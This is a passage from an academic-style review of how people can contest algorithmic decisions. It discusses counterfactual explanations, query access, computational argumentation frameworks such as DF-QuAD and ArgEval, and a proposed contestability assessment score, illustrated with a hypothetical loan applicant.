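Huang and Grote also reach a pessimistic conclusion, through a different argument. They consider common reasons for demanding that a decision be revoked and ask whether a counterfactual would help the person make that case.

Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case led to a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring for low-skill service jobs. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have been offered an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. He cannot blame the test if this is false, and even if it is true, he still has to show that his illness caused the low score and was not relevant to the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that his illness had not affected his work,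 but another applicant might receive the same counterfactual and have no such evidence.

Other cases require less argument. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be sufficient grounds to contest the decision. But a counterfactual can vary only features that the model uses. If Ana's lender does not use sex as a feature, she cannot directly test how the model would have treated a man with the same file. She can remove the career break and see what changes, but she would still have to argue that counting the break disadvantages women.

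Several attributes may also matter only in combination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Checking two attributes therefore takes three counterfactuals. With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ⁿ combinations, including the person's actual file, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 counterfactuals to check. Ten attributes require 1,023. The number grows faster when attributes have more than two values. Five ethnic categories, two sexes and six age bands require 5 × 2 × 6 − 1 = 59 counterfactuals, compared with seven for three yes-or-no attributes.

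Huang and Grote see this growth as a serious burden. A computer can run a thousand queries quickly, so I expect most of the burden to come from interpreting the results and from what they might reveal about the model.

Looking only for changed decisions can also miss a factor that counted against an applicant. Suppose a career break lowers any applicant's estimate by 0.05. Without the break, Ana's estimate would rise from 0.66 to 0.71, and she would get the loan. Another applicant's estimate would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, and they would still be refused. The break counted equally against both, but only Ana has a counterfactual that shows it.

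Counterfactuals are less useful when a pattern is sound in general but wrong for one person. The vegan man with thalassaemia could learn that the model would not have predicted chronic fatigue if he ate meat. To contest the prediction on that basis, he would have to know that a vegan diet can lower iron levels, that low iron can cause fatigue, and that his disorder can raise iron levels. Developers would also struggle to choose the most useful counterfactual for him in advance, because they would need to know where the model fails, and they would usually have tried to fix a failure they knew about.

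Whether a counterfactual exposes an error in the data is partly luck. A counterfactual about income would expose the error in Ana's data, but an equally true one about debt would not. This is why Huang and Grote prefer to show people their records. Wachter and colleagues' argument for counterfactuals is stronger when the file is very large. Ana can easily read twenty entries, but someone with tens of thousands would benefit from knowing which to check first.

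### Who chooses the explanation

A lender that wants to avoid a challenge has an incentive to tell Ana about her debt and not her income. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking", meaning that a decision maker selects the explanations that serve its own interests. They propose requiring the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that the main reason for a decision may not be the reason to contest it. For example, an applicant whose race was a minor factor needs to know about it if being of a different race would have changed the outcome.

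*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows how much choice a decision maker has over which explanation to give. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as developers looking for bugs in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as an applicant contesting a refusal. Having many explanations helps in a cooperative setting, but in an adversarial one it lets the organisation choose whichever is safest for it.

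In a test on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations under a common type of model. The organisation had further choice because it could change the model. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from a model based on decision trees also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision.

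Methods that divide an estimate among the features leave even more room for choice, because there is no single correct way to divide it. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same prediction by the same model. One version of SHAP, a widely used method, gave a lot of weight to the first feature, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. In a separate test, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels.

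SHAP's results can also depend on the group it compares a person with. If the lender compared Ana with all applicants, her career break would count against her. If it compared her only with people who had taken an equally long break, the break would get no weight, because everyone in the group would share it. Ana could not point to an arithmetical mistake in either calculation.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after a decision are unsuitable for adversarial settings. Their experiments show that an organisation could mislead people without lying, but not how often this happens. The criticism is more damaging for feature weights than for counterfactuals. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, such as whether an income of 31,000 would have led to approval, but there is no similar test of whether income "really" contributed 40% of a refusal.

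The main danger with counterfactuals is what the lender leaves out. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggested that something like a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation under EU law, so a lender might try to comply by making a true statement about Ana's debt that mentions neither her income nor her career break.

### Enough for a review

An explanation that cannot justify overturning a decision may still meet the lower review standard, which Huang and Grote adopt.

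Theorem 1 is a good example. If two people should receive the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the decisions is wrong. That is a strong reason to look again at the refused person's case, though it does not prove that they should have been approved. The borrower who would have succeeded by asking for 38 more could reasonably demand a review. To decline the review, the lender would have to explain why the difference might matter.

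A LIME weight with the wrong sign is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some nearby estimate is wrong. I would take it more seriously when the person's own estimate is close to the threshold, since a small error could have changed the decision. A counterfactual showing that Ana's career break was decisive would also justify a review.

A low review standard does not help people who never receive the relevant explanation. Several researchers therefore propose letting people ask the model their own questions.

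### Letting people query the model

Bordt and colleagues argue that query access makes explanations redundant. An outside examiner has to query the model to check whether the organisation's explanation is accurate, and can use the same access to test the model directly for discrimination. This argument is convincing for an auditor who can make thousands of queries, but someone with only a few could still use an explanation as a hint about what to test first.

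Three recent papers propose giving affected people this access. The most detailed proposal is in *Beyond Explanation*, by the independent researcher Matthew Stewart. None of the three reports a trial with real applicants.

| | Huang and Grote | Freiesleben and colleagues | *Beyond Explanation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Multi-shot counterfactuals | What-if access | Counterfactual interrogation |
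| Main use | Testing a person's own suspicions about a decision | Checking whether wrong data affected the decision | Finding out whether the system reacts to differences that should not matter |
| What the person learns | Whether a change would alter the decision | The model's estimate for other inputs | A score, a confidence interval and a percentile |
| Limit | A limited number of queries, not specified | A limited set of relevant inputs | 50 queries per decision |
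| Support | Case workers and fuller documentation of the model | None specified | Standard sets of tests, plain-language reports and publicly funded testing services |
| Result that counts | A serious possibility of error | A reversal once the data are correct | Any of four specified changes |

Under Stewart's proposal, a person could request access within 30 days of an adverse decision. The organisation would have to provide the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favour. Any of these results would be grounds for appeal:

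- A change to the input reverses the decision.
- A change moves the person by more than 15 percentile points.
- A change moves a person near the threshold by more than 5 points.
- At least three changes have effects that match a known pattern of discrimination.

The organisation would then have to justify the difference, but the decision would not be reversed automatically. The 15-point rule could help people far from the threshold, whose decisions rarely change in response to a single feature. Stewart presents the figures as starting points that regulators could adjust, and acknowledges that the estimate of random variation behind them has no peer-reviewed support.

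Stewart illustrates the proposal with Maria, a fictional 58-year-old job applicant. A hiring system scores her at 0.42, below the required 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and replacing her name with "Michael Gordon" raises it to 0.58. The name should clearly be irrelevant, but the graduation year is more debatable because a later year might also imply less experience. Stewart leaves such disputes to whoever hears the appeal.

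In all three proposals, a query shows what the model does but not what it should do. Ana could prove that the career break mattered by removing it, but she would still need a norm under which it should not have mattered.

The limit of 50 queries is enough to test every combination of five yes-or-no attributes, which takes 31 queries, but not of six, which takes 63. Stewart argues that people need to detect only whether a system is sensitive to a feature, and that standard tests for protected characteristics would take 10 to 15 queries. But these tests could miss discrimination that appears only when several attributes change together. The proposal also mentions a limit of 10 queries a month across all applications. Taken literally, this would prevent anyone from using all 50 within a month.

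Query limits are meant to stop people from gaming the system by learning which answers to fake. Stewart points to fair housing testing in the United States, where testers have submitted matched applications since 1968 without causing the gaming that critics feared. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because trained testers do most of this work and are not trying to get a home, while a refused borrower may want to apply again. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people tend to be better placed to exploit knowledge of which answers to fake. For fraud detection, where gaming could do more harm, Stewart would let only licensed representatives examine the system.

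Lenders may also worry about trade secrets. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a complex model, which is plausible, but they could be enough to copy a simple one. A logistic regression with 20 numerical features has 21 unknown numbers, one weight for each feature and a constant. Each exact estimate gives one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. The lender could round its answers or give only the decision, but the applicant would then learn less.

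Privacy creates a similar conflict. According to Huang and Grote, people may be able to infer sensitive information from a model's answers, and the technical protections work only if the number of queries is limited. A lower limit makes a person less likely to find grounds to contest.

Organisations could also cheat. A lender might recognise test queries and answer them with a fairer model than the one it uses for real decisions. Stewart compares this to emissions testing fraud and proposes unannounced audits, compulsory records of how the system handles tests, and penalties.

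Even a fair and generous system would be of limited use to people who do not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare such people to a patient with a headache who knows everything about their own life but not which part is the cause. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the model and the law and can ask the right questions, although this would add to the cost. Ana can notice without help that her income figure is wrong, but she might not think to ask about her career break.

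## Defining contestability as a structured argument

Ana could query the model and learn that she was refused the loan because of her career break, but this would not tell her whether the lender was entitled to count it. To settle that, she and the lender would have to exchange reasons. Several research groups have tried to define contestability in terms of such an exchange, or of the norms the two sides can appeal to. Many of them use computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents arguments and the conflicts between them in a form a program can evaluate.

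### How a program decides which arguments to accept

The simplest version, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, ignores the content of the arguments and records only which ones attack which. One argument attacks another if accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. Suppose the dispute over Ana's career break consists of three arguments:

- A, from the lender: Ana has a gap in her employment, so we should refuse the loan.
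- B, from Ana: The gap was parental leave, which your own policy tells you to ignore.
- C, from the lender: The policy covers only leave that an employer has confirmed, and your file contains no confirmation.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The program accepts any argument that has no attackers left and rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts C and rejects B. A then has no attackers left, so the program accepts A, and the refusal stands.

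A set of arguments S defends an argument if members of S attack all of that argument's attackers. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The last step adds nothing, so {A, C} is the grounded extension.

Suppose Ana now submits a letter from her employer confirming the leave. The letter adds a new argument, D, which attacks C. The program accepts D, rejects C, accepts B and rejects A. The refusal is no longer supported, although nobody disputes that there was a gap.

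Sometimes this procedure doesn't produce a winner. If A and B attacked each other and there were no other arguments, the program would accept neither. Less cautious methods would find two acceptable sets, {A} and {B}, without choosing between them. Many systems therefore record how strong each argument is. Some also record support, such as a payslip that backs up a claim about income.

### Checking a decision against written norms

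In *Contestable Black Boxes*, an early formal proposal, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) point out that an explanation does not directly reveal whether a decision broke a rule. They want every contestable system to have a *compliance contract*, a formal specification of the constraints it must meet. Contesting a decision then means asking for a check that the system met those constraints in that case, rather than entering a dialogue.

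To write the contract, developers and lawyers first list the relevant laws and policies and turn them into conditions a computer can check. They then express the conditions in a formal language and discuss the result with the organisation's staff and, where possible, users and regulators.

The paper's example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. When customers complained, the airline first told the German competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority considered this irrelevant, but cleared Lufthansa because the cheaper fare classes had sold out and each class's price range was comparable to previous years. Aler Tubella and colleagues turn these findings into two norms. The airline must sell all the seats in a cheaper class before it offers a more expensive one. The price range of a class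 must also stay within 30% of its average for the same route and day over the previous five years.

Whoever picks the figure, here 30%, largely decides in advance which complaints can succeed. "Comparable to previous years" could just as well mean within 10%, and 30% is also the size of the increase that customers complained about.

To check a past decision, the organisation needs a record of the inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time and the version of the model it used. If some records are missing, it can rerun the decision under monitoring, which would still catch some violations. It could also check every decision automatically, but this might be slow and expensive, so the paper suggests that it may be better to check only contested decisions.

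Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their approach to work best when the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. One such rule is that parental leave must not change a decision, which the lender can check by rerunning the model without Ana's career break. But the lender can't check whether the income on file is correct by monitoring the model, because that depends on what Ana earns.

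The contract could also work against Ana. If a regulator has accepted the contract, the lender could have a complaint dismissed by proving that the system followed it. If the contract had no norm about parental leave, she would have nothing to check.

In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions*, Henin and Le Métayer (2021) require anyone who challenges or justifies a decision to refer to a norm, meaning an independent standard for a good decision, and provide evidence that it applies to the case. The norm can be an explicit rule, an objective such as avoiding defaults, or a set of past decisions that serve as a reference. Their prototype, Algocate, applies this framework to credit decisions.

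Under this framework, Ana could cite a rule against counting parental leave, and the lender could respond by citing the objective of avoiding defaults. Each might show that their norm applies. For the program to reach a result, someone would have to write the norms in a form it can evaluate and decide beforehand which one takes priority.

### Five components and three targets

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, define contestability by what the two sides must be able to do. The contested system needs three components:

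- a model M, which computes an output M(x) from an input x;
- an explanation method E, for the model or its outputs;
- a redress method R, for fixing problems that someone has successfully raised.

The contester, who may be a person or another AI system, needs a ground generator G, a way of producing grounds for the challenge. Both sides need a means of interaction I, such as a conversation or a formal language.

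The paper illustrates the definition with a lender that uses three rules:

1. If an applicant is employed and has had no career breaks, they have continuous employment.
2. If they have continuous employment, they get the loan.
3. If they do not have continuous employment, they do not get the loan.

A challenge can have any of three targets.

| Target | Example | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
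| The output | An applicant objects to the refusal | None, although one can make the challenge stronger |
| The reasoning in this case | An applicant objects to how the lender applied rules 1 and 3 to them | A local explanation that reveals the reasoning |
| The whole model | A regulator objects that rule 1 defines continuous employment too strictly | A global explanation |

A method such as LIME might show Ana that her career break counted against her. An explanation that included the rules would also show that it did so because the lender does not treat people who have taken parental leave as continuously employed. She could then object to that definition, and the lender could provide redress by adding an exception for parental leave to rule 1.

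The rules also rely on an assumption about the burden of proof. Rule 1 gives one way to have continuous employment but does not exclude others, so a career break implies a refusal only if the system treats continuous employment as false whenever it can't prove it. This convention is called negation as failure, and ordinary logic does not use it. Leofante and colleagues allow either reading. Under negation as failure, the system refuses by default any applicant whose situation the rules don't cover, and Ana might reasonably want to contest that default too.

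The definition sets aside challenges to incorrect inputs as trivial, because correcting an input doesn't require a change to the model. This excludes Ana's simplest complaint, that the lender has the wrong income on file. The error-based definition does the opposite, covering the wrong income but leaving out her objection to counting parental leave at all.

Leofante and colleagues also do not specify when a challenge succeeds. They propose using computational argumentation for this, and cite existing work on explanation, redress and interaction. But theirs is a position paper, and they acknowledge that combining these parts into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

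### Ana's appeal as a dialogue

Dignum and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding who wins. The person affected and a representative of the system take turns to put forward arguments, each of which has a premise and a conclusion. The paper lists seven kinds of argument as examples. Here is how Ana might use each of them:

| Kind of argument | What Ana might argue |
|---|---|
| Values | It is unfair to penalise parents for taking leave. |
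| Norms | The law prohibits indirect sex discrimination. |
| Factual error | I earn 42,000, and here is my payslip. |
| Instantiation error | You applied your policy for business loans, but this is a personal loan. |
| Misplaced "counts as" | You counted my leave as a gap in employment, but I still had my job. |
| Similarity | You approved someone with the same income, debts and leave. |
| Counterexample | You said only an unbroken work history shows a stable income, but a permanent contract shows it too. |

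The arguments also differ in how they support their conclusions. A *supposition* simply asserts something and is the weakest. An *association* derives its conclusion from premises. A *perception* rests on the system's inputs, such as an identity document, and is generally the strongest. Otherwise, an argument's strength depends on the context.

Ana's appeal would begin with the lender's supposition that it should refuse the loan. Ana supposes the opposite, which amounts to asking why. The lender answers with an association: her income is 24,000 and she has a gap in her employment, so her estimate is below 0.70. Each premise counts as a supposition until someone disputes it.

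Ana disputes the income, and the lender points to the figure on file. She answers with her payslip. Both sides rely on a document, so the outcome depends on which one ranks higher under the rules for this kind of appeal. If a payslip outranks a figure a clerk typed in, the lender needs a new argument. It cannot rely on the career break alone, because with the correct income the model gives Ana 0.78 despite the break.

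The dialogue ends when one side has no argument strong enough to change the current result. If that side is the lender, Ana's appeal succeeds; otherwise, it fails. Dignum and colleagues represent all possible dialogues about a case as a tree, with the contested decision at the root. Each endpoint can carry obligations and permissions. For example, if Ana wins on her income, the lender might have to correct her file and approve the loan. The institution could thus specify redress in advance, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not do.

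Ana's complaint about parental leave is harder to resolve. The lender could argue that people with employment gaps repay less often, and Ana could reply that parental leave should not count. If the lender's policy explicitly exempts parental leave, Ana's argument is stronger. Otherwise, the two sides can debate which argument is stronger, but they may just repeat their original disagreement.

The stopping rule also favours people who argue well. If Ana didn't think to mention her payslip, she would lose, even though the lender's figure was wrong. The lender could reduce this problem by showing her the permitted kinds of argument or giving her an adviser.

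Loizos Michael, who co-wrote the paper, has formalised the approach further and, with Christodoulos Ioannou, built a prototype automated arbitrator. Dignum and colleagues report no test with people actually appealing a decision.

### Changing the weights to reach a desired outcome

In quantitative argumentation, each argument starts with a *base score* between 0 and 1, which represents its strength before anyone has replied. A program then adjusts the score for attacks and supports. One common method, called DF-QuAD, combines the strengths of an argument's attackers, v₁, v₂ and so on, into a single number:

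vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

It combines the supporters into vₛ in the same way. If v₀ is the base score, the final strength is

v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) when the attacks are stronger, and v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) otherwise.

In the dispute over Ana's career break, suppose A and C have base scores of 0.7, B has 0.8, and the employer's letter has 0.9.

| Argument | Base score | Strength before the letter | Strength after the letter |
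|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuse because of the gap | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| B: the policy ignores parental leave | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| C: no employer has confirmed the leave | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

Each attack or support can also have a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. The table uses weights of 1. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) defines the contestability problem as finding weights that give a particular argument a desired strength s.

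Suppose Ana wants to reduce the strength of A to 0.3 before she has the letter. She can do so by lowering the weight of C's attack on B from 1 to about 0.41. A's strength can only range from 0.14, when B's attack has full weight and C's has none, to 0.70, when B's attack has no weight. Yin and colleagues prove that, under the usual scoring methods, every value between these extremes can be reached as long as the arguments do not form a loop.

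Their algorithm calculates how sensitive the chosen argument's strength is to each weight. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to move the strength toward the target, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. If 1,000 rounds are not enough, it tries again from a different starting point.

They tested it on randomly generated graphs and always set the target halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths:

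| Test | Graphs | Success | Highest average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs resembling recommender systems | 10 to 100 arguments | 100% | Under 1.5 seconds |
| Graphs resembling small neural networks | Up to 904 connections | 100% | 12.5 seconds |

These results show that the search works when a solution exists. No users took part, so the results don't show whether users would understand or want the changes.

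The paper's main example shows how little adjusting the weights can change a rating. A system rates a film at 0.827, and a user would prefer 0.3. Removing the support from the film's acting, the most influential factor, lowers the rating only to 0.802. The film's themes matter less, and the only direct attack, from its writing, is very weak. By the paper's figures, no choice of weights could bring the rating below about 0.78. To reach 0.3, the user would have to change the base scores or add an argument.

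This definition closely resembles the formula for recourse. Recourse methods keep the model fixed and search for changes to the person's features that produce the desired result, while Yin and colleagues keep the arguments and their base scores fixed and search for changes to the weights. In both cases, someone chooses the desired result first. That is reasonable for film recommendations, where the user's taste is the standard. But Ana's wish to get the loan does not justify giving C's attack a weight of 0.41, and the lender could use the same algorithm to strengthen the case for refusal.

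### Correcting an argument for every case

A successful challenge can also change how a system handles other people's cases. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) call this global contestability in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. They require a mechanism that people can inspect and that faithfully represents how the system reaches its results. Contesting part of the mechanism in one case must be able to improve its performance on other cases.

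The ArgEval system recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A large language model (LLM) first reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each treatment, it writes general arguments for and against, gives each argument a base score and states when it applies. When a patient's case comes in, the LLM extracts the relevant facts. The program then removes the arguments that do not apply and calculates a score for each treatment with DF-QuAD. Because ArgEval uses the same general arguments for all patients, correcting one argument can affect many recommendations.

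Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 short descriptions of invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five levels of general health, three tumour locations and two sexes. For each patient, ArgEval had to classify nine treatments as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", making 3,240 recommendations in total. The correct answers came from rules that a cancer specialist reviewed and helped write.

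The researchers tried eight versions of ArgEval with each of two LLMs, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. They also asked the LLMs to score the treatments directly.

| Method | Match with gpt-oss-20b | Match with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Worst version of ArgEval | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Best version of ArgEval | 84.9% | 88.2% |

The scoring was lenient because the ranges for the three answers overlapped. A score of 0.4, for example, matched both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended". The best version of ArgEval was about as accurate as an LLM alone, and every version needed much less computation. But a poor set of general arguments affects every patient, which probably explains the wide range of results.

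For a case study of contestation, the researchers took a version of ArgEval with a match rate of 80.1% and looked at one patient for whom it ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. One was a high dose of radiotherapy. The arguments against it correctly favoured a lower dose for elderly patients, but the arguments for it outweighed them. The researchers raised the base scores of the opposing arguments slightly and lowered those of the supporting ones. The other treatment was surgery, which ArgEval had failed to rule out for a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The researchers fixed this by clarifying the descriptions of two facts that the LLM had to extract.

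These changes raised the match rate across all 360 patients to 87.8%, adding about 250 correct recommendations. The corrected version beat the LLM alone by about three recommendations out of 3,240.

This is the best evidence so far that contesting one case through arguments can improve others. However, the researchers knew the correct answers and chose the changes themselves. The patients also differed in only a few respects. A third had a tumour in the thalamus, so correcting the rule for that location was bound to affect many cases. Real patients vary more, and a correction that helps one may harm another.

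If Ana's lender used such a system, a successful objection to the career-break argument could help every applicant who had taken parental leave. The lender would need to decide who may make such a change and whether to test its effect on other applicants first.

### Who sets the strengths?

A small change in a base score can reverse a decision. Suppose Ana's lender refuses a loan whenever the strength of argument A is above 0.5. Before she submits the letter, A's strength is 0.53, so the lender refuses her. If C had a base score of 0.6 instead of 0.7, A's strength would fall to 0.48 and the lender would approve her. It is hard to see what evidence could show that 0.6 is right and 0.7 is wrong.

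Someone also has to decide which arguments to allow. If a computer is to help decide appeals, Dignum and colleagues would have each institution draw up a strict list of allowed arguments based on its policies and the law. They accept that people could contest the list itself. Aler Tubella and colleagues would reduce the risk of a one-sided contract by consulting users and regulators, but only where possible.

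Writing all the arguments by hand would also take a lot of work. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) suggests that LLMs can do much of it. The LLM would draft the arguments and link each to its source, and a separate program would calculate which ones to accept. Users could then add arguments or change the strengths of existing ones. For example, the system might recommend a drug because a patient's symptoms match a disease that the drug treats. If a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes the drug unsafe, the program recalculates and may recommend against it.

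This makes the arguments easier to write but not necessarily correct. ArgEval has LLMs write the arguments and assign base scores, and its match rate ranged from 44% to 88% depending on the LLM and the settings. A user can see a doubtful score and dispute it, which is harder with the weights inside a neural network. But Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether inspecting and correcting the arguments would take longer than making the decision without the system.

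### Most models do not use arguments

Ana's lender uses a statistical model, and its estimate of 0.66 doesn't come from weighing arguments. One solution is to replace the model, as ArgEval does, but a lender may not want to give up a model that predicts repayment well.

Another approach is to translate the model into an argument graph. According to Yin and colleagues, some neural networks can be read this way, with neurons as arguments and connections as attacks or supports. This is mathematically convenient, but a neuron rarely corresponds to a reason that an applicant could understand. Leofante and colleagues describe a more practical example called FIND, which shows users the words that each neuron in a text classifier responds to. Users can switch off neurons that seem biased, and developers then retrain the model without them. A loan model has no words to display, so its users would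 need some other way to see what each neuron does.

The last option is to leave the model alone and argue about its decisions. Dignum and colleagues treat the model as a black box and ask whether the lender can justify the output. This works with any model, and it lets Ana dispute her income or the use of parental leave. But the lender's arguments may not reflect how the model reached its estimate. Ana could win her appeal while the model continued to mark down other parents, unless the lender also had to change the model.

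### Should an AI system referee?

In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that AI systems cannot and should not referee challenges to their own decisions, because these challenges are disputes about facts and norms. In one of the essay's examples, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debt is too high relative to their income. The applicant might argue that the figures are wrong, or that a fair-lending norm should override the bank's policy, and someone has to judge both claims.

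Diakopoulos also emphasises power. An organisation may withhold information, deny responsibility or delay, whereas in an idealised process the person can demand an explanation and get an answer. Courts, political bodies and the media can put pressure on the organisation in different ways, but a program that calculates which arguments win cannot make the lender take part.

Some supporters of computational argumentation want to keep human judges. Vasileiou and colleagues would leave values and context to people, who could judge a logically valid conclusion ethically unacceptable. Dignum and colleagues allow for either automatic or computer-aided arbitration. Of the two, only computer-aided arbitration fits easily with the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR.

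In a computer-aided appeal, the program could show that Ana's letter defeats the lender's only reply to her argument about parental leave. A person would still decide whether the letter is genuine and whether the policy covers her kind of leave.

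## Defining contestability as a property that can be scored

Definitions based on error or argument mostly concern a single decision, such as Ana's refusal. An auditor may want to know how contestable the lender's whole system is, and whether the next version is more contestable. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) formally defines contestability for whole systems and provides a score from 0 to 1.

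### A definition drawn from 92 papers

Moreira and colleagues started with a literature review. Their database search found 94 records, of which 60 remained after they removed duplicates and screened the rest. They then added 32 papers, 23 of them from a preprint server, for a total of 92. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract definitions and other details from the papers, then analysed the results.

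The paper defines contestability as a property of AI systems that lets affected people challenge, scrutinise and influence a system's present outcomes or future decisions. Its purposes are to let people dispute outcomes, help organisations find weaknesses by studying the complaints, and make clear who is responsible for the system. A system is contestable *by design* if its model is transparent and the means of challenge are built in. It is contestable *post hoc* if people have to rely on approximate explanations, audits or appeals.

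This covers both Ana's wrong income and her objection to the use of parental leave, but it does not specify how much influence she must have.

### Two logical conditions

In the formal version, A is the AI system, which turns an input x into a decision d. S is the set of stakeholders, and P(s) is what stakeholder s can do. The function E turns a decision into an explanation r, and C is the set of actions people can take to challenge or influence the system. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

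*Explanation-level contestability* requires that

∀d ∈ D, ∀s ∈ S, ∃r = E(d): r → c ∈ C, given P(s).

For every decision and every stakeholder, the explanation must lead to at least one action the stakeholder can take. A lender would fail this requirement if it sent Ana a page of feature weights she couldn't use.

Almost any real lender would fail too, because the condition covers every pair of decision and stakeholder. Ana would have to be able to act on the explanation of a stranger's loan decision. E also depends only on the decision d. If the only decisions were "approve" and "refuse", everyone who was refused would get the same explanation, so d presumably has to include the details of the case.

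*System-level contestability* requires that

∃E, C such that ∀s ∈ S, ∃x ∈ X, d = A(x), r = E(d), c ∈ C: φ(c, d, A) = True.

In words, there is a way of explaining decisions and a set of actions such that, for every stakeholder, a challenge succeeds on at least one input. The predicate φ is true when a challenge succeeds, meaning that the decision is corrected or the system changes, for instance through a model update, a data revision or an audit.

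This condition is much too easy to meet. It requires only one successful challenge per stakeholder, and the input need not be that person's own case. A lender that reversed one refusal for each customer and threw away all their other appeals would pass. Read literally, the condition is even weaker, because the stakeholder s does not appear in φ and so one successful challenge can count for everybody. If the lender once corrected a stranger's file, the condition would hold for Ana even if nobody read her appeal. The explanation r doesn't appear in φ either, so it need not have helped anyone.

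The larger gap is in φ itself, because Moreira and colleagues give examples of success but no rule for when a challenge *should* succeed. By their examples, Ana's complaint would be successful if it triggered an audit, even if she never got the loan. A challenge would also be successful if a lender reversed a sound refusal just to placate a persistent customer.

The other formal definitions could fill part of this gap. Under the error-based definition, Ana's challenge over her income should succeed because the lender's model approves her once the figure is corrected. For parental leave, φ could depend on who wins a structured argument. A better system-level condition might then be that whenever a person has good grounds, under the chosen standard, to contest a decision about them, some action open to them leads to redress.

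### Combining the conditions

Moreira and colleagues combine the two conditions with a success rate:

Contest(A) = α Contest_XLC(E) + β Contest_SLC(A) + γ min SR(A, s).

XLC and SLC stand for the explanation-level and system-level conditions, each presumably counting as 1 if it holds and 0 if not. SR(A, s) is the share of stakeholder s's challenges that succeed, and the minimum is the share for the stakeholder who does worst. The paper sets no values for the weights α, β and γ.

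Using the minimum stops a lender from hiding its treatment of some people behind a good average. But if every applicant is a separate stakeholder, one person who loses a hopeless appeal reduces the minimum to zero, and people who never appeal have no success rate. The minimum makes more sense when stakeholders are groups. If parents won 10% of their appeals and other applicants won 40%, the minimum would be 0.10, and an auditor could ask why parents won less often. A lender could still raise the minimum by granting groundless appeals.

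### The Contestability Assessment Score

The score that Moreira and colleagues propose for practical use contains none of these three terms. An organisation fills in a questionnaire about eight properties of its system. The points for each property, sₚ, are divided by the maximum and multiplied by a weight λₚ:

CAS = Σ λₚ × sₚ / sₚᵐᵃˣ.

The last two columns below show the paper's main example, a deep learning system that helps hospital radiologists to read chest X-rays.

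| Property | How a system earns full marks | Weight | Radiology points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The model is explainable by design | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | End users can contest, not only experts | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | Detailed logs that users and auditors can see | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | Any safeguards are present | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
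| Adaptivity | Developers retrain or update the system after feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | An independent outside body audits the system | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | Ten features, such as free appeals and clear timelines | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | Users give top ratings to ten statements | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

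The system scores 0.551 although patients cannot appeal. Only clinicians can contest a result, which earns half the points for openness, and points from other criteria make up for the loss. This can happen with any weighted sum. A system that nobody could contest would get zero for openness and ease of contestation, but it could still score 0.81 overall.

A lender could score even higher by letting everyone appeal and rejecting every appeal. If it also never changed its model, it would lose the marks for adaptivity and one of the ten points for ease of contestation, but could still score 0.893. It would earn the questionnaire's point for publishing statistics on past appeals, such as success rates, even if the published success rate were zero.

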